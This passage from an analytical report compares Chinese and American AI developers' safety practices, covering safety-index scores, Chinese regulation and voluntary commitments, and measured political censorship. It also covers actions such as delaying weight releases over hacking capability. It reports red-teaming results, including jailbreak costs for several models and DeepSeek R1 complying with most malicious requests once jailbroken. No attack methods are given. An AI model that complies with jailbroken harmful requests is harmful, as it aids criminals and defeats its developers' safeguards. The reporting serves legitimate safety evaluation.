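In other ways, Z.ai is more open with outsiders than DeepSeek. Unlike DeepSeek, it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute noted in December 2025 that Z.ai had begun to share more about how it assesses risk. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, so a developer evidently doesn't need the income of Google or Meta to build a model that resists well-known attacks. Skill may matter more than money, because developers teach models to refuse requests mainly in the later stages of training, which Interconnects considers a particular strength of Z.ai's.

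In the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, scores varied more among American developers than between the American and Chinese averages. The five American companies averaged 1.78 points and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of 1.04. Anthropic and xAI, both American, were 2.01 points apart, and xAI scored below the Chinese average.

Tests of the models show a similar spread. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit Far.ai, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four American models reliably. Far.ai found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and the costs varied more than a hundredfold. Google had more computing power than any Chinese developer and a model near the front of the race, so neither a small budget nor a poor competitive position can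 explain Gemini's weakness.

### Chinese rules and voluntary commitments

China regulates AI services more closely before release than the United States does, but mostly for other kinds of harm. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the main requirements. Since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. They must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, respect individual rights and are reasonably transparent and reliable.

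A national standard from April 2025 turns these goals into detailed criteria for the tests companies run before release, though it is only a recommendation. It covers 31 risks involving content, discrimination, fair business, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework does discuss weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it is not binding.

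The government has also had little capacity to test for these dangers itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's counterpart to the British and American AI institutes did not seem set up to test advanced models. In July 2026 the authorities began building a national safety benchmark. It addresses leaks of private data and false statements, among other problems, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

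Voluntary commitments go further on paper. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to assess safety before release and to keep testing their models with simulated attacks. An update in July 2025 added a commitment on the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and self-replicate, but it did not publish the results. The old jailbreak that still worked on V4 Pro suggests that DeepSeek either tested too little or did not act on what it found.

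Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The companies had published safety results for 31 of these models, and only nine of the 31 had results by their launch date. The companies may have run other tests privately. The count includes years when few developers anywhere published such results, and it covers only Chinese companies, so it can't show how much more American developers disclose.

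### Political censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking

If developers mainly fix the defects that their regulator punishes, Chinese models should be strict about politics and weaker on dangers that the rules barely cover. In November 2025, CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking political questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A Chinese regulator would consider an answer that contradicts the Party a defect, and Moonshot seems to have removed this defect most thoroughly in Chinese, the language that the regulator's own public reads.

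DeepSeek's R1-0528 fits the same explanation. It was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, although Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese. It also complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when jailbroken. DeepSeek evidently had the skill to shape its model's answers, so the weak protection against crime seems to reflect the company's priorities more than its ability.

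However, this comparison isn't quite fair, because users normally ask political questions directly, whereas the 94 percent is for requests with a jailbreak. V4 Pro refused every harmful request that Struppek and colleagues made without one. A fairer test would try the same jailbreaks on political questions. If they broke the censorship just as easily, both kinds of safeguard would be equally weak, and regulation would explain less.

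The language gap may also come from the training data. Chinese censors remove a lot of political criticism from the internet, so a model that learns from Chinese text will tend to repeat the official view even if its developer does nothing to encourage this. Moonshot may have deliberately added to this effect, but CAISI's figures can't show by how much.

Regulation seems to affect what companies do in the areas it covers. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Chinese companies for several practices that domestic rules encourage or require, including labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Such rules also apply to a company's domestic rivals, so following them puts it at less of a disadvantage than taking a precaution alone. But regulation can't explain why Z.ai's safeguards were better than DeepSeek's, because both companies face the same rules.

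### More cautious releases since August 2026

Chinese developers have become more careful as their models have become more dangerous. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that selected security organisations tested the model during the delay, and contrasts the two-week wait with the lasting limits that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable hacking models.

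Z.ai's two-week delay was short compared with the two months for which Anthropic kept the abilities of Mythos Preview from the public, and Z.ai can't recall the weights now. But Z.ai was a follower by most measures and had no obvious legal duty to wait, so the delay suggests that a follower can respond to hazard too. It would have been stronger evidence of caution if Z.ai had shown that it was willing to keep the weights private after a bad result.

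Other companies took similar steps that autumn. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model and was the first major Chinese AI company to include third-party tests for severe risks. Alibaba added new guardrails to its flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

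Moonshot's decision is the most useful for judging the effect of race position. In July its safeguards had failed to stop Kimi K3 from writing exploits. Three months later it gave up some of its new model's ability, even though the model ranked second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index. The company's culture probably changed little in that time, and it remained an open-weight developer. Moonshot took more precautions as it drew closer to the leaders, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts when capabilities are public. The greater danger of Moonshot's new model explains the decision better than race position does.

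Government pressure may have contributed. China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and biological risks by early September, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026), and the government published version 3.0 of its safety framework that month. Officials have since announced plans for laws covering the whole life of an AI system. Companies that expected such laws had a reason to act early, whatever their competitive position. If the laws impose the same tests for hacking and biological dangers on every Chinese developer, the remaining differences between Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot should show more clearly what each company chooses for itself.
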